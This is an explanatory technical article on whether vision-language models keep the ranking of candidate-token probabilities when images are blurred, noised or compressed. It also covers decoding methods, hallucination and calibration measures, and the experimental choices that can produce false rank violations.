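# Rank consistency of output token probabilities in vision-language models under image corruption

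## Token probabilities, damaged images and two kinds of error

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes a picture and text as input and writes text in reply, such as a caption or an answer to a question. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities depend on the picture, so a model asked what animal is in a photograph of a dog should give "dog" a higher probability than "wolf", "fox" or "cat". The few tokens whose probabilities an experimenter compares are the candidate tokens, and their ranking for a single image is the within-image order. Rank consistency is the degree to which that order stays the same when blur, noise or compression damages the picture.

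Rank consistency is of interest mostly because a disturbed ranking might reveal two kinds of error. A model may name something that is not in the picture, or it may give its answers probabilities that do not match how often they are right.

### From picture to next word

Most of these models have three parts (*Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, a projector maps those vectors into the space the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them together with the prompt. In the Qwen3-VL family, the projector is a small two-layer network that combines each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one visual token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The language model then handles the visual tokens much like text. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the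 same treatment in the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, where patch vectors enter the language model's context like the embedding of any other token.

The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) notes that models of this type take in visual tokens but generate only text tokens. The image can therefore influence the output only by changing the probabilities of text tokens.

The last layer of the language model produces one number for every vocabulary entry, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. With $v$ for the image, $x$ for the prompt, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens already written and $z_k$ for the logit of token $k$, the probability that $k$ comes next is

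$$p(k \mid v, x, y_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to one. If the vocabulary held only "dog", "wolf", "fox" and "cat", with logits of 4.0, 3.0, 1.5 and 0.5, their probabilities would be 0.676, 0.249, 0.055 and 0.020. Softmax preserves the ranking within one image because a larger logit gives a larger exponential and all candidates share the same denominator.

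A decoding method then picks a token using these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "dog". Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would pick "wolf" about one time in four. A setting called temperature adjusts the draw. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula that divides each logit by the temperature before softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises "dog" from 0.676 to 0.875 and lowers "wolf" to 0.118, without changing the order. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) points out that sampling at a temperature of zero is the same as greedy decoding.

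Holtzman and colleagues found that text sampled from the full distribution of GPT-2 Large was incoherent. They attributed this to the tail of the distribution, where tens of thousands of tokens are each improbable but together get drawn too often. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, keeps only the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it keeps "dog" and "wolf", whose probabilities total 0.925, and drops the other two. Top-k sampling instead keeps a fixed number of tokens.

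The effect of a ranking change therefore depends on the decoding method. If "cat" and "wolf" trade places, greedy decoding still outputs "dog", but nucleus sampling can now output "cat", which it could not before. If "fox" and "cat" trade places at the bottom of the ranking, neither method's output changes, though a measure of rank consistency over the four words would detect the swap.

### Damage in five steps

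The usual method for corrupting images comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It applies 15 types of algorithmically generated corruption to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The types fall into four families: noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts. Many imitate problems that occur in real photography. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, motion blur when the camera moves quickly, and JPEG artefacts when software compresses the file. Each type has five levels of severity, which makes 75 corrupted versions of every clean image. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-C, set the five-level convention that later work on vision-language models has followed.

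The severity steps are ordered within each corruption but are not comparable across corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich observed that fog hides an object's class more often than a change of brightness does, and they corrected for this by dividing each classifier's errors by those of an older network, AlexNet, on the same corruption. *SwordBench* (2026) measured the accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and found that Gaussian noise visibly hurt accuracy from severity 3, while shot noise, a similar corruption, did so only from severity 4. Averaging results across corruptions at severity 3 therefore mixes quite different amounts of lost information.

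### Hallucination and the language prior

A hallucination is output that the image does not support, most often the mention of an absent object. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) describe a captioning model that wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for an image with no fork. To find out where the word came from, they trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. The image model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. The text model's top predictions for the last word were fork, spoon and bowl. The preceding words made "fork" likely regardless of what the image showed, and this influence of the text is called the language prior.

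Among the captioning models in that study, the ones that hallucinated more also tended to make mistakes that the text-only model would have made. Those networks were small and predate today's large language models, but later systems show a similar pattern. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) found that in four models, on average, between 42% and 55% of the hallucinated objects in an image were among the ten most frequent objects in MSCOCO, a photograph collection with labels for 80 kinds of object. This may partly reflect the image-and-text training data as well as what the language model learned from text, but both can make a word more probable regardless of what the picture shows.

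Two measures of hallucination recur in this literature. CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced, is the share of objects mentioned in a model's image captions that are absent from the images, judged by human object labels and human captions. A second version is the share of captions that mention at least one absent object.

POPE, from Li and colleagues, consists of yes/no questions such as whether there is a chair in the image. Half are about objects in the image and half about absent objects. The absent objects are either chosen at random, taken from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or taken from those that most often appear alongside the objects in the image.

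Both CHAIR and POPE have flaws that matter when relating hallucination to rankings. CHAIR is sensitive to the prompt. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for a "brief description" instead of a "short caption", the share of its captions that mentioned an absent object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%, though the captions also became longer. POPE avoids that problem, and because its answers are only yes or no, an experimenter can compare two obvious candidate tokens.

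POPE takes its labels from MSCOCO, and some of them are wrong. *RePOPE* (2025) re-annotated the images and found enough mistakes to shift the ranking of models noticeably. *SpecLook* (2026) used the corrected labels to recheck 234 answers that its system gave from a single view of the image and that POPE marked as wrong. Of these, 137 were right, 41 were removed as ambiguous, and 56 were clear errors. Label errors will make up a large share of a strong model's apparent mistakes, because it makes few real ones, and the share should be lower for weaker models. Apparent hallucinations on POPE are therefore worth checking against the images before they are used to calculate a correlation.

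### Calibration and its error

A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often its answers are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Confidence here means the probability the model assigns to the answer it gives.

No single answer can show whether this holds, so the standard measure works on groups. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

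$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Take 100 answers to four-option questions and two bins, split at 0.5.

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | 40 | 0.40 | 18/40 = 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Above 0.5 | 60 | 0.90 | 45/60 = 0.75 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.11. Because ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, the slight underconfidence in the low bin and the overconfidence in the high bin both add to the total.

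Accuracy and calibration can change independently. Guo and colleagues trained an image classifier whose test error fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse, as measured by likelihood on test data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that adjusting the temperature, which rescales all logits by one number, changes a classifier's confidences but not its accuracy. In the dog example above, this raised the confidence from 0.676 to 0.875, and the order of the words stayed the same. Calibration can therefore improve or worsen considerably without any change in within-image order, so a high ECE on damaged images does not prove that the rankings have changed.

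### What should happen to the ranking

Should the ranking of candidate words stay the same when the image gets worse, and what does it mean if the ranking changes? In *VORD*, Neo and Chen (2024) asked the closely related question of whether token probabilities keep a ranked order as the input image is modified.

It seems fair to expect a stable ranking when an image is only slightly damaged. Hendrycks and Dietterich, writing about image classifiers and very small changes to the picture, argued that the top five predictions should not "shuffle chaotically". It is less clear whether to expect the same under heavy damage. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) add increasing Gaussian noise to a picture of a black banana among colourful fruit. The probability of "black" falls, and the model comes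 to favour "yellow" and "green", the colours bananas usually have in text. They interpret this as the model relying more on its language prior. The illustration uses only one picture, so it does not show how often such reversals occur.

It is also debatable whether the end of that sequence is a failure, because a changed ranking counts against a model only while the image still shows what the question is about. Once noise has completely hidden the banana, "yellow" is the sensible guess, and a model that still ranked "black" first would have no evidence for it. Similarly, *SwordBench* leaves out severity 5 because damage at that level often obscures the object.

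Even then, the damage to the image may not be the cause. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to identify dog breeds from the internal features of LLaVA-1.5. The classifiers reached 91.9% accuracy on the vision encoder's output and 88.7% after the projector, but the model's own written answers were right only 19.9% of the time, with no blur or noise added. So a scrambled ranking of breeds in a blurred photograph might occur because the blur destroyed detail, or because the language model makes poor use of detail that the encoder still supplies.

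Top-1 accuracy, the share of questions on which the highest-ranked candidate is correct, does not show whether the lower-ranked candidates keep their order. In the dog example, the clean probabilities are 0.676 for "dog", 0.249 for "wolf", 0.055 for "fox" and 0.020 for "cat". Suppose blurring the photograph lowers "dog" to 0.40. The remaining 0.60 could be split over "wolf", "fox" and "cat" as 0.33, 0.16 and 0.11, which keeps the order, or as 0.15, 0.10 and 0.35, which moves "cat" from last place to second. "Dog" still ranks first in both cases, so accuracy does not change.

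In practice, image damage can lower the probability of a model's answer without changing the answer. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) used BENCH-C, a set of questions selected because damage tends to change the answers. They found that 76.8% of originally correct answers stayed correct, with the probability of the chosen option falling by 0.019 on average. This small drop concerns only the top option, and the order of the other options could have stayed the same or changed completely without affecting it.

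## Choosing which ordering to test

"Rank consistency" can refer to two different comparisons. An experimenter can rank several words by probability for one image and check whether corruption reorders them, or follow a single word and check whether its probability falls as corruption increases. A model can pass one test and fail the other, so a claim that rankings survive corruption means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

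### Two definitions

Let $p_0(a)$ be the probability of token $a$ given the clean image, and $p_s(a)$ its probability given the same image at severity $s$. The prompt and any words already written stay the same. The within-image order survives the damage if, for every pair of candidate tokens $a$ and $b$,

$$p_0(a) > p_0(b) \;\Rightarrow\; p_s(a) > p_s(b)$$

The across-severity order concerns one token at a time. It holds for token $a$ if

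$$p_0(a) \ge p_s(a)$$

and, over a full series of five severities, if $p_0(a) \ge p_1(a) \ge \dots \ge p_5(a)$. With four candidates, the within-image order involves six pairs for each damaged image, while the across-severity order involves one comparison for each token that the experimenter chooses to follow.

Suppose a model is given a photograph of a dog and assigns "dog", "wolf", "fox" and "cat" the probabilities in the top row below. The other rows show four made-up results of corrupting the photograph.

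| Image | dog | wolf | fox | cat | Within-image order | Across-severity order for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 | | |
| Damaged, case A | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.08 | kept | holds |
| Damaged, case B | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | kept | violated |
| Damaged, case C | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.30 | violated | holds |
| Damaged, case D | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | violated | violated |

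All four combinations can occur, so neither order implies the other. In case A the ranking is intact, although "wolf" and "fox" both become more probable. A test that required every word to lose probability would count two violations, but nothing has gone wrong. The picture is less clear, so the model gives "dog" a lower probability.

Yes/no questions allow fewer combinations of failures. If "yes" and "no" share all the probability and the model answers correctly on the clean image, the ranking can flip only if the correct answer's probability falls from above 0.5 to below it. That fall agrees with the across-severity order, so both orders can fail together only when the model starts out wrong, for instance if the probability of a correct "yes" rises from 0.3 to 0.6 after corruption.

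### Why some token must rise

The across-severity order cannot hold for every token, unless the damage has no effect at all. Probabilities add up to one for the clean image and for the damaged one, so the changes cancel out:

$$\sum_a \bigl[p_0(a) - p_s(a)\bigr] = 1 - 1 = 0$$

If no token's probability rose, every term in this sum would be zero or positive. Since the terms add up to zero, each would have to be zero, and the two distributions would be identical. Therefore, if one token's probability falls, at least one other's must rise.

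The requirement therefore makes sense only for image-supported tokens, which name something the clean image shows. In a photo of a dog, "dog" should lose probability as the dog becomes harder to see, but "wolf" need not and may well gain probability.

Even this restricted version can mislead when several candidates are correct. For example, the next word in a caption might be "dog" or "frisbee", both visible, with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45. If blur hides the small frisbee but not the dog, the probabilities might become 0.70 and 0.15. "Dog" rises because a correct alternative is no longer visible, so the rise isn't evidence that the model ignores the image. The test is more reliable on questions with exactly one correct option.

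The choice of tokens to include in the sum also matters. The probabilities of the four animal words can all fall together if probability moves to words outside the set, such as "animal" or "blurry". Many experiments avoid this by rescaling the candidates' probabilities to add up to one. Sui and colleagues do so by applying softmax to the answer options alone, while Neo and Chen do not rescale. Rescaling can reverse a comparison across severities. If "dog" has 0.30 out of a candidate total of 0.50 on the clean image and 0.24 out of 0.30 on the damaged image, its raw probability falls but its share rises from 0.60 to 0.80. Rescaling does not change the order within an image, because it divides every candidate's probability by the same number.

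### What temperature changes

Temperature rescales all logits alike, so it never changes the within-image order. It can, however, reverse an across-severity comparison.

Take three tokens with logits of (2, 2, 0) for the clean image and (4, 4.5, 0) for the damaged one.

| Temperature | First token, clean | First token, damaged | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.468 | 0.375 | falls |
| 4 | 0.384 | 0.400 | rises |

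The model and images are the same in both rows. The reversal happens because corruption lowered the first token's logit relative to the second token's but raised it relative to the third's. The first token had been level with the second and fell half a logit behind it, while its lead over the third grew from 2 to 4. At temperature 1, the third token has little probability to lose (0.063 on the clean image), so the first token's loss to the second outweighs any gain from the third. At temperature 4, the third token's probability drops from 0.233 to 0.147, and enough of that goes to the first token to raise its probability overall. The change in the first token's probability switches sign at a temperature of about 2.3.

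With only two candidate tokens, "yes" and "no", changing the temperature cannot change how images rank by the probability of "yes", because a smaller logit lead over "no" gives a smaller probability at any temperature. With more candidates, the ranking can depend on temperature. An experimenter can avoid this by using the logit difference between the supported token and one named rival. Otherwise, the experimenter has to keep the temperature fixed and report it with the result.

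Jeong, Choi and Yu (2026) point out in *ReWEIGH the Evidence* that ranks stay the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the scores, whereas a probability also depends on how sharply peaked the whole distribution is. They converted the language model's internal vector at each image position into a ranking of words and recorded the probability of the tenth-ranked word. Over 500 images, the typical ratio between the 90th and 10th percentiles of that probability across positions was 13.8 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 7.8 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Giving all positions the same logit scale reduced the ratios only to 11.0 and 4.2.

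Those measurements compare places within one image, not a clean image with a corrupted one. But if corruption also flattens or sharpens a distribution, a token's probability could change substantially while its rank stays the same.

### From classifier confidence to VORD

The across-severity idea has a forerunner in work on image classifiers. Noh, Park and colleagues (2023), in *RankMixup*, wanted classifiers whose confidence better matched their accuracy. They used mixup, a training technique that blends two images pixel by pixel:

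$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda) x_j$$

A mixing coefficient $\lambda$ of 0.8 gives a picture that is 80% the first image and 20% the second. Ordinary mixup also blends the labels, so the classifier learns to answer 80% cat and 20% dog. Noh and colleagues thought such labels could mislead, and they kept only an ordering: a classifier should be more confident about the original image than about a blend, and more confident about a light blend than a heavy one. With $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_j$ as the coefficients of two blends, and $p$, $\tilde{p}_i$ and $\tilde{p}_j$ as the probabilities for the original and the two blends, their condition is

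$$1.0 \ge \lambda_i \ge \lambda_j \;\Leftrightarrow\; \max_k p_k \ge \max_k \tilde{p}_{i,k} \ge \max_k \tilde{p}_{j,k}$$

A footnote limits this to coefficients of at least 0.5. Below that, the second image dominates, and at 0.1 the blend is almost a clean copy of it.

The condition compares the highest class probability, whichever class has it. If a classifier assigned 0.60 to "dog" for a photograph of a dog, then 0.70 to "wolf" and 0.20 to "dog" after the photograph was damaged, the condition would fail because the highest probability rose, even though the probability of "dog" fell. Each image has only one highest probability, so the sum-to-one problem does not arise.

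Noh and colleagues used the ordering as a training penalty. On ImageNet, the version that ranks several blends lowered the expected calibration error of a ResNet-50 classifier from 9.10% to 3.93% and raised accuracy from 73.96% to 74.86%. Ordinary mixup lowered the error only to 7.07%, so the ordering seems to help beyond the effect of blending. A simpler version requires the original to score above a blend by a set margin. Raising that margin from 2 to 5 increased the calibration error on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10 from 1.01% to 13.13%. Noh and colleagues attribute the harm from large margins to underconfidence.

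Neo and Chen list RankMixup among the calibration methods that inspired VORD, their method for rejecting or penalising tokens that gain probability when the image is altered. Their condition starts in the same way, but follows a particular token $y_t$ instead of the highest probability:

$$1.0 \ge \lambda_i \ge \lambda_j \;\Leftrightarrow\; P(y_t \mid v, x) \ge P(y_t \mid \hat{v}, x)$$

Here $v$ is the original image, $\hat{v}$ the modified one and $x$ the prompt. The left-hand side has two mixing coefficients, but the right-hand side has only one modified image. As written, the condition therefore compares the original with a single modified image and does not rank modified images against each other.

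Neo and Chen require monotonicity, meaning that a token's probability should not go up as the image gets worse. They call this a "transitive property", which is confusing because transitivity means that if A is at least B and B is at least C, then A is at least C. That is true of any three probabilities, so no model could violate it. Their equation doesn't restrict which tokens it covers, but they refer to "tokens of interest" in the accompanying text, and some such restriction is necessary because the probabilities sum to one.

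Their evidence is one illustrated example. They asked a model to describe an image in detail and compared its token probabilities for the original image with those for a mixup version. "Person" and "bicycle", which they mark as undesirable, became more probable with the altered image. They regard this as useful because the rise makes the words easy to identify as hallucinations. "Water", which they mark as desirable, should have become much less probable but did not.

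So only "water" violates the across-severity order for image-supported tokens. One case shows that violations happen, but Neo and Chen conclude more broadly that these models "do not exhibit well-ordered token probability distributions", and they don't report how often violations occur. This violation may not be the result of a fault in the model. A detailed description has many possible correct next words, and "water" may have kept its probability because another correct word lost some. The image blended into the original may also have contributed to the probability of "water". Because the example follows individual words from one image to another, it provides no evidence about the within-image order.

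### Looking for a violation rate

No later study seems to have reported how often image-supported tokens break the across-severity order. The nearest is by Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens*. They had a fine-tuned LLaVA-v1.5-7b describe 500 photographs from MSCOCO and compared each word's probability with its probability under a very noisy version of the image. Their noise scale runs from 0 to 1,000, and they set it to 900, which leaves little to see. For each token they calculated

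$$d = \frac{p_0 - p_s}{\max(p_0,\, p_s)}$$

They call a token image-positive if $d$ is at least 0.25, image-negative if it is below −0.25, and image-invariant in between. Noise raises the probability of an image-negative token by more than a third. They then counted how many real and hallucinated objects fell into each group.

Counting the real objects in the image-negative group would nearly give a violation rate, but Shen and colleagues present the counts only in a chart and state no rate. A rate from these data would probably be too low anyway. A rise from 0.30 to 0.35 gives a $d$ of −0.14, which puts the token in the invariant group although its probability went up. The tokens also come from descriptions the model wrote, so they tend to be words to which it gave a high probability with the clean image, and high probabilities have more room to fall than to rise.

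Most of the objects, both real and hallucinated, were in the image-invariant group. One reason is that earlier text can almost completely determine a word. In a caption mentioning a "Nintendo Wii console", the opening "N" and the word "console" depended on the image, while the tokens in between hardly responded to noise. A tiny rise or fall in the probability of such tokens is weak evidence about the image. A count of violations should therefore be accompanied by the size of the changes as well as their direction.

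Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, counted violations of severity order in accuracy rather than token probability. They applied 42 types of corruption at low, medium and high severity and recorded a violation whenever a model lost less accuracy at one level than at the level below it. They describe the violation rates as substantial. On MMBench, a general test of visual understanding, glass blur (which shuffles nearby pixels) reduced accuracy less as its severity increased. The Qwen3-VL models lost an average of 6.96 percentage points at low severity, 5.59 at medium and 4.10 at high, and the InternVL3.5 models lost 9.81, 8.28 and 7.11 points.

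Some of the other violations may be chance. The MMBench sample had 869 questions, so one changed answer shifts the score by about 0.12 points, which can be enough to create a violation. Saxena and colleagues argue that their fixed random seeds exclude sampling variance, but fixed seeds only make the corruption repeatable, and a different set of questions could still give a different result. The glass blur pattern is more convincing because the differences are larger and recur across model families.

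Testing the across-severity order over the full chain from $p_0$ to $p_5$ assumes that each step removes more of what the model can use. If low glass blur harms a model more than high glass blur, a rise in the correct token's probability from low to high blur is a reasonable response to an easier image. Evaluators can avoid mistaking a badly ordered severity scale for a model failure by first checking that accuracy falls at each step, or by comparing each corrupted image only with the clean one.

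The data needed to count violations properly may already exist. Sui and colleagues paired the clean image for each of 849 multiple-choice questions with versions corrupted in 19 ways at five severities, for a total of 80,655 pairs, and obtained the probabilities of all options for each pair. The measures they list include accuracy and whether the top option stays the same, but none that tests either of the two orderings. Because they chose questions that respond to corruption, a violation rate from this set would not apply to ordinary questions.

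### Matching the ordering to the purpose

The within-image order is the right test of whether a damaged image will change a model's shortlist of answers, since nucleus and top-k sampling draw only from the top of the ranking. It is also safer for comparing models whose temperature settings are unknown or whose probabilities differ in sharpness. On yes/no questions, it shows only whether the answer changed, because there are just two tokens to rank. With more candidates, there are many pairs to compare, which rank statistics can summarize.

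The across-severity order is better suited to testing whether a word depends on the picture or on the language prior. The test needs a token that the clean image supports, preferably the only correct option, and a corruption that makes the question harder. Claims about absent objects need separate treatment because the order applies only to tokens the clean image supports. A rise in the probability of "person" when the photograph contains no person may reveal the language prior, but it does not violate the order.

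RankMixup's comparison of the highest probability across images is more relevant to calibration than the order of probabilities within one image, because expected calibration error uses the confidence of the chosen answer.

A model that ignored the image would pass all of these tests, because its probabilities would be identical at every severity, so its ranking would never change and no token would rise. To detect this, an experimenter can measure how much accuracy the model loses when the image is removed. Saxena and colleagues found an average loss of 46.7 percentage points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions. On MMMU-Pro, one model, Qwen3-VL-4B, did slightly better on average with corrupted images than with clean ones. A stable ranking on MMBench is therefore much better evidence that a model can still use a corrupted image than a stable ranking on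 MMMU-Pro.

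## Preparing the candidate tokens and the damaged images

A comparison of any ordering must use the same words, after the same text, for two images that differ only in the damage. Several common experimental choices break one of these conditions without causing a visible error, and the result can look like a change in the model's ranking.

### Choosing the candidates

Candidate tokens are easiest to choose for multiple-choice questions. The prompt labels the options with letters, and the experimenter compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". Each letter is normally a single token, and exactly one is correct. However, a letter doesn't name anything in the picture, and its probability may partly reflect the model's bias toward a certain position in the list.

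The candidate tokens "yes" and "no" suit questions about absent objects, as in POPE, but they give only one pair to rank. $k$ candidates give $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so an MMMU-Pro question with ten options gives 45.

Candidate names from one category, such as "dog", "wolf", "fox" and "cat", make the lower ranks more meaningful. A blurred dog looks more like a wolf than a cat, so the order of the wrong answers carries some visual information. This works only if the model can use the names correctly. Chandhok and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 named everyday objects in the Pascal VOC photographs correctly 90.2% of the time but bird species only 34.6% of the time. A larger language model helped with dog breeds, but LLaVA-NEXT's accuracy rose only from 31.0% with 7 billion parameters to 49.4% with 34 billion. Everyday categories are a better choice, since preserving the ranking of breeds for the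 clean image has little value if that ranking is mostly wrong.

The experimenter can also use the model's top $k$ tokens for the clean image. This requires no labels and covers the tokens that the model is likely to sample. But the list may include articles, punctuation and fragments of words. It also favours tokens whose probability happens to be high for the clean image, so it misses those that enter the top $k$ only after the damage. Combining the top $k$ tokens from both images includes these missing tokens and gives between five and ten candidates when $k = 5$.

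### Listing the options in the prompt

Listing the candidates in the prompt can change their ranking. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, asked Qwen3-VL-4B where objects were in photographs. The model was right 72.1% of the time when the prompt listed the possible answers, and 55.7% of the time when the prompt asked only for a single word and the researchers picked the most probable valid answer.

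Listing the options also changed how the model used the picture. When the task was naming objects, information normally passed directly from the image positions to the final position in the prompt, but with the options listed, much of it passed through the words of the question first. A ranking that stays consistent under image damage in a multiple-choice test may therefore change when the model describes the same picture freely.

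Open questions carry a different risk, because the model may give a higher probability to a word that is not among the candidates. Salazar and colleagues drew shapes at the top, bottom, left or right of a plain picture and asked for the position. The correct word ranked first among those four for all 400 pictures, but the most probable word in the whole vocabulary was "center" for 184 of them. When random noise replaced the picture, the top word was "now" every time, and the correct direction never reached the top five.

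Ranking the four directions under noise would thus compare words that the model was unlikely to write. The experimenter can detect this by adding up the candidates' raw probabilities for each image before rescaling them. If the total falls from 0.90 to 0.05, the order of the candidates has little bearing on the model's output.

### Names with several tokens and synonyms

Many object names consist of more than one token. Salazar and colleagues used the first token to represent the whole name, so "baseball" represented "baseball bat". This method is simple, but it cannot distinguish "baseball bat" from "baseball glove", and it can rank objects in the wrong order. Suppose "baseball" has a probability of 0.20, and "bat" has a probability of 0.70 after "baseball". The full name then has a probability of 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14. If "dog" has a probability of 0.16, the first-token method ranks "baseball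 bat" above "dog", even though the full name "baseball bat" is less probable.

Multiplying the token probabilities is more accurate, but it needs an extra calculation for each name. Some experimenters also divide the logarithm of the product by the number of tokens so that long names do not rank lower just because they have more tokens. This can change the ranking again, so it is best to choose a rule before looking at the results and apply it to every image.

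Spaces and capital letters also matter because "dog", "Dog" and "dog" with a space before it are often separate tokens. Starting the answer for the model helps fix which form comes next. For photographs, Salazar and colleagues started it with "It is a", which makes a noun the natural next word. However, "a" also makes "apple" and "umbrella" unlikely whatever the picture shows. Their comparison avoids this bias because none of the 22 object names in their list starts with a vowel.

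Synonyms can produce false violations of the across-severity order. Suppose a clean photograph gives "dog" 0.30 and "puppy" 0.25, and a blurred version gives them 0.35 and 0.05. The probability of "dog" has risen, but the combined probability of the two words has fallen from 0.55 to 0.40. The blur has hidden the dog's age, so some probability has shifted to the more general word. Summing the probabilities of synonyms removes this violation, provided the experimenter chooses the groups beforehand.

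### Keeping the text the same

The order of the options must stay the same for the clean and damaged images. If "dog" is option A for the clean image and option C for the damaged one, a model's bias toward option A would look like an effect of the damage. Sui and colleagues kept the options, their order and the prompt fixed so that only the image changed.

A fixed order holds the preference constant but doesn't remove it. As the damage hides more of the picture, the ranking may drift towards the letters the model favours by default. Four rotations of a four-option list put every option in every position once. The experimenter can run both images with each rotation and average each option's probability across the rotations, matching options by their content.

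In captions, the words before the compared token also have to match. A model might describe a clean photograph as "A dog is running" and the blurred version as "A blurry photo of a dog". By the third word, the preceding text is different, so any change in probability could come from the text alone.

Teacher forcing solves this problem by supplying the preceding words instead of letting the model write them. The experimenter gives the model the same caption with each image in turn and records the probabilities at the same position. In Neo and Chen's definition, both probabilities depend on the same preceding tokens.

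The supplied text can give away the answer. After "A dog is chasing a ball. The", "dog" is likely even with no image. Comparing only the first mention of each object reduces this problem, and running the same text with a blank image shows how much of the probability comes from the text.

A less obvious leak occurs when software reuses intermediate results from text it processed with the original picture. Salazar and colleagues replaced the picture with noise but kept the model's internal representations of the question from the original run. Of the open questions it had originally got right, Qwen3-VL-4B still answered between 81.9% and 100% correctly, depending on the task. They did this deliberately to trace how information flows, but doing it by accident would make the model look almost immune to image damage. The software therefore has to process the question afresh for every image.

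When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, it is harder to keep the text before the answer identical for both images, because the reasoning will differ between them. Reusing the clean image's reasoning with the damaged image would give the model a description of the clean picture. Direct answers are therefore easier to test, but the results may not apply to the reasoning mode. Saxena and colleagues found that the largest loss on MMMU-Pro from any single corruption was 9.0 percentage points for Qwen3-VL-8B answering directly and 23.1 points for its "thinking" version. The thinking version also started from a higher score (50.0% against 35.2%), so its score had further to fall.

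### Probabilities from logits or repeated sampling

If the model's logits are available, one run per image is enough. The raw probabilities are worth saving because the rescaled shares of the options can be calculated from them, but not the reverse.

If the token probabilities are not available, the experimenter can ask the same question many times at a temperature above zero and count the answers. An option that appears in 30 of 100 replies gets an estimated probability of 0.30. At a temperature of one, with no tokens cut off, these frequencies estimate the model's own probabilities. Nucleus or top-k sampling would set the probabilities of unlikely options to zero and erase their order.

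Sui and colleagues compared logits with sampling on Qwen3-VL-Plus, a closed model, using the Robustness Alignment Score (RAS), which measures whether damage makes the distribution over answer options more or less reliable. RAS was −0.037 with logits and −0.036 with sampling. The agreement is encouraging but rests on only 100 questions, with one type of corruption at five severities. That corruption was also fairly harmless, lowering accuracy by 0.022 when measured with logits, whereas the same model lost 0.084 across all 19 types. RAS is also an average over many questions, so errors in individual estimates can cancel out. The agreement is therefore little evidence that sampling ranks the options correctly for any one question.

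The sampling error for a single question is large. Suppose the true probabilities of two options are 0.30 and 0.25, and the experimenter draws $n = 100$ answers. The two frequencies come from the same draws, so the standard error of their difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_a + p_b - (p_a - p_b)^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.55 - 0.0025}{100}} \approx 0.074$$

This is larger than the difference of 0.05. By the normal approximation, the two options appear in the wrong order in about 23% of samples and tie in about 4%. When one option's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.25 between two images, the draws are independent, so the standard error is 0.063 and the fall appears as a rise about 19% of the time.

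Sampling errors inflate the number of rank violations. If damage had no effect, and two options had probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25 for both the original and damaged images, two separate sets of 100 draws would still rank them in opposite orders about one time in three. Counting every swap would make a perfectly stable model look seriously unstable. Unlikely options may also never appear. An option with a probability of 0.01 is absent from 100 draws 37% of the time.

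About 840 draws per image would reduce the chance of misordering two options with probabilities 0.30 and 0.25 to 2.5%. Doing this for all 80,655 damaged images in BENCH-C would take about 68 million requests. Sampling is more practical for averages over many questions, or for pairs of options whose probabilities are far apart. In either case, a second set of draws for the clean image shows how many swaps occur by chance.

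### Access through commercial interfaces

Sui and colleagues note that closed models do not always return scores for the answer options. They report a logit-based result for Qwen3-VL-Plus but not for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Providers can change this access between versions, so a test request is a more reliable way to check it than a published experiment.

The request should include an image, because an interface might support token probabilities for text prompts only. The experimenter should then check how many tokens have probabilities listed at each position. If the reply lists only the most probable tokens, a missing candidate is known only to have a lower probability than the last token listed. The order of two missing candidates is unknown, and treating them as tied at zero would bias the result. Candidates are also more likely to be missing when the image is badly damaged, which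 is when the test needs their probabilities.

### Types of damage

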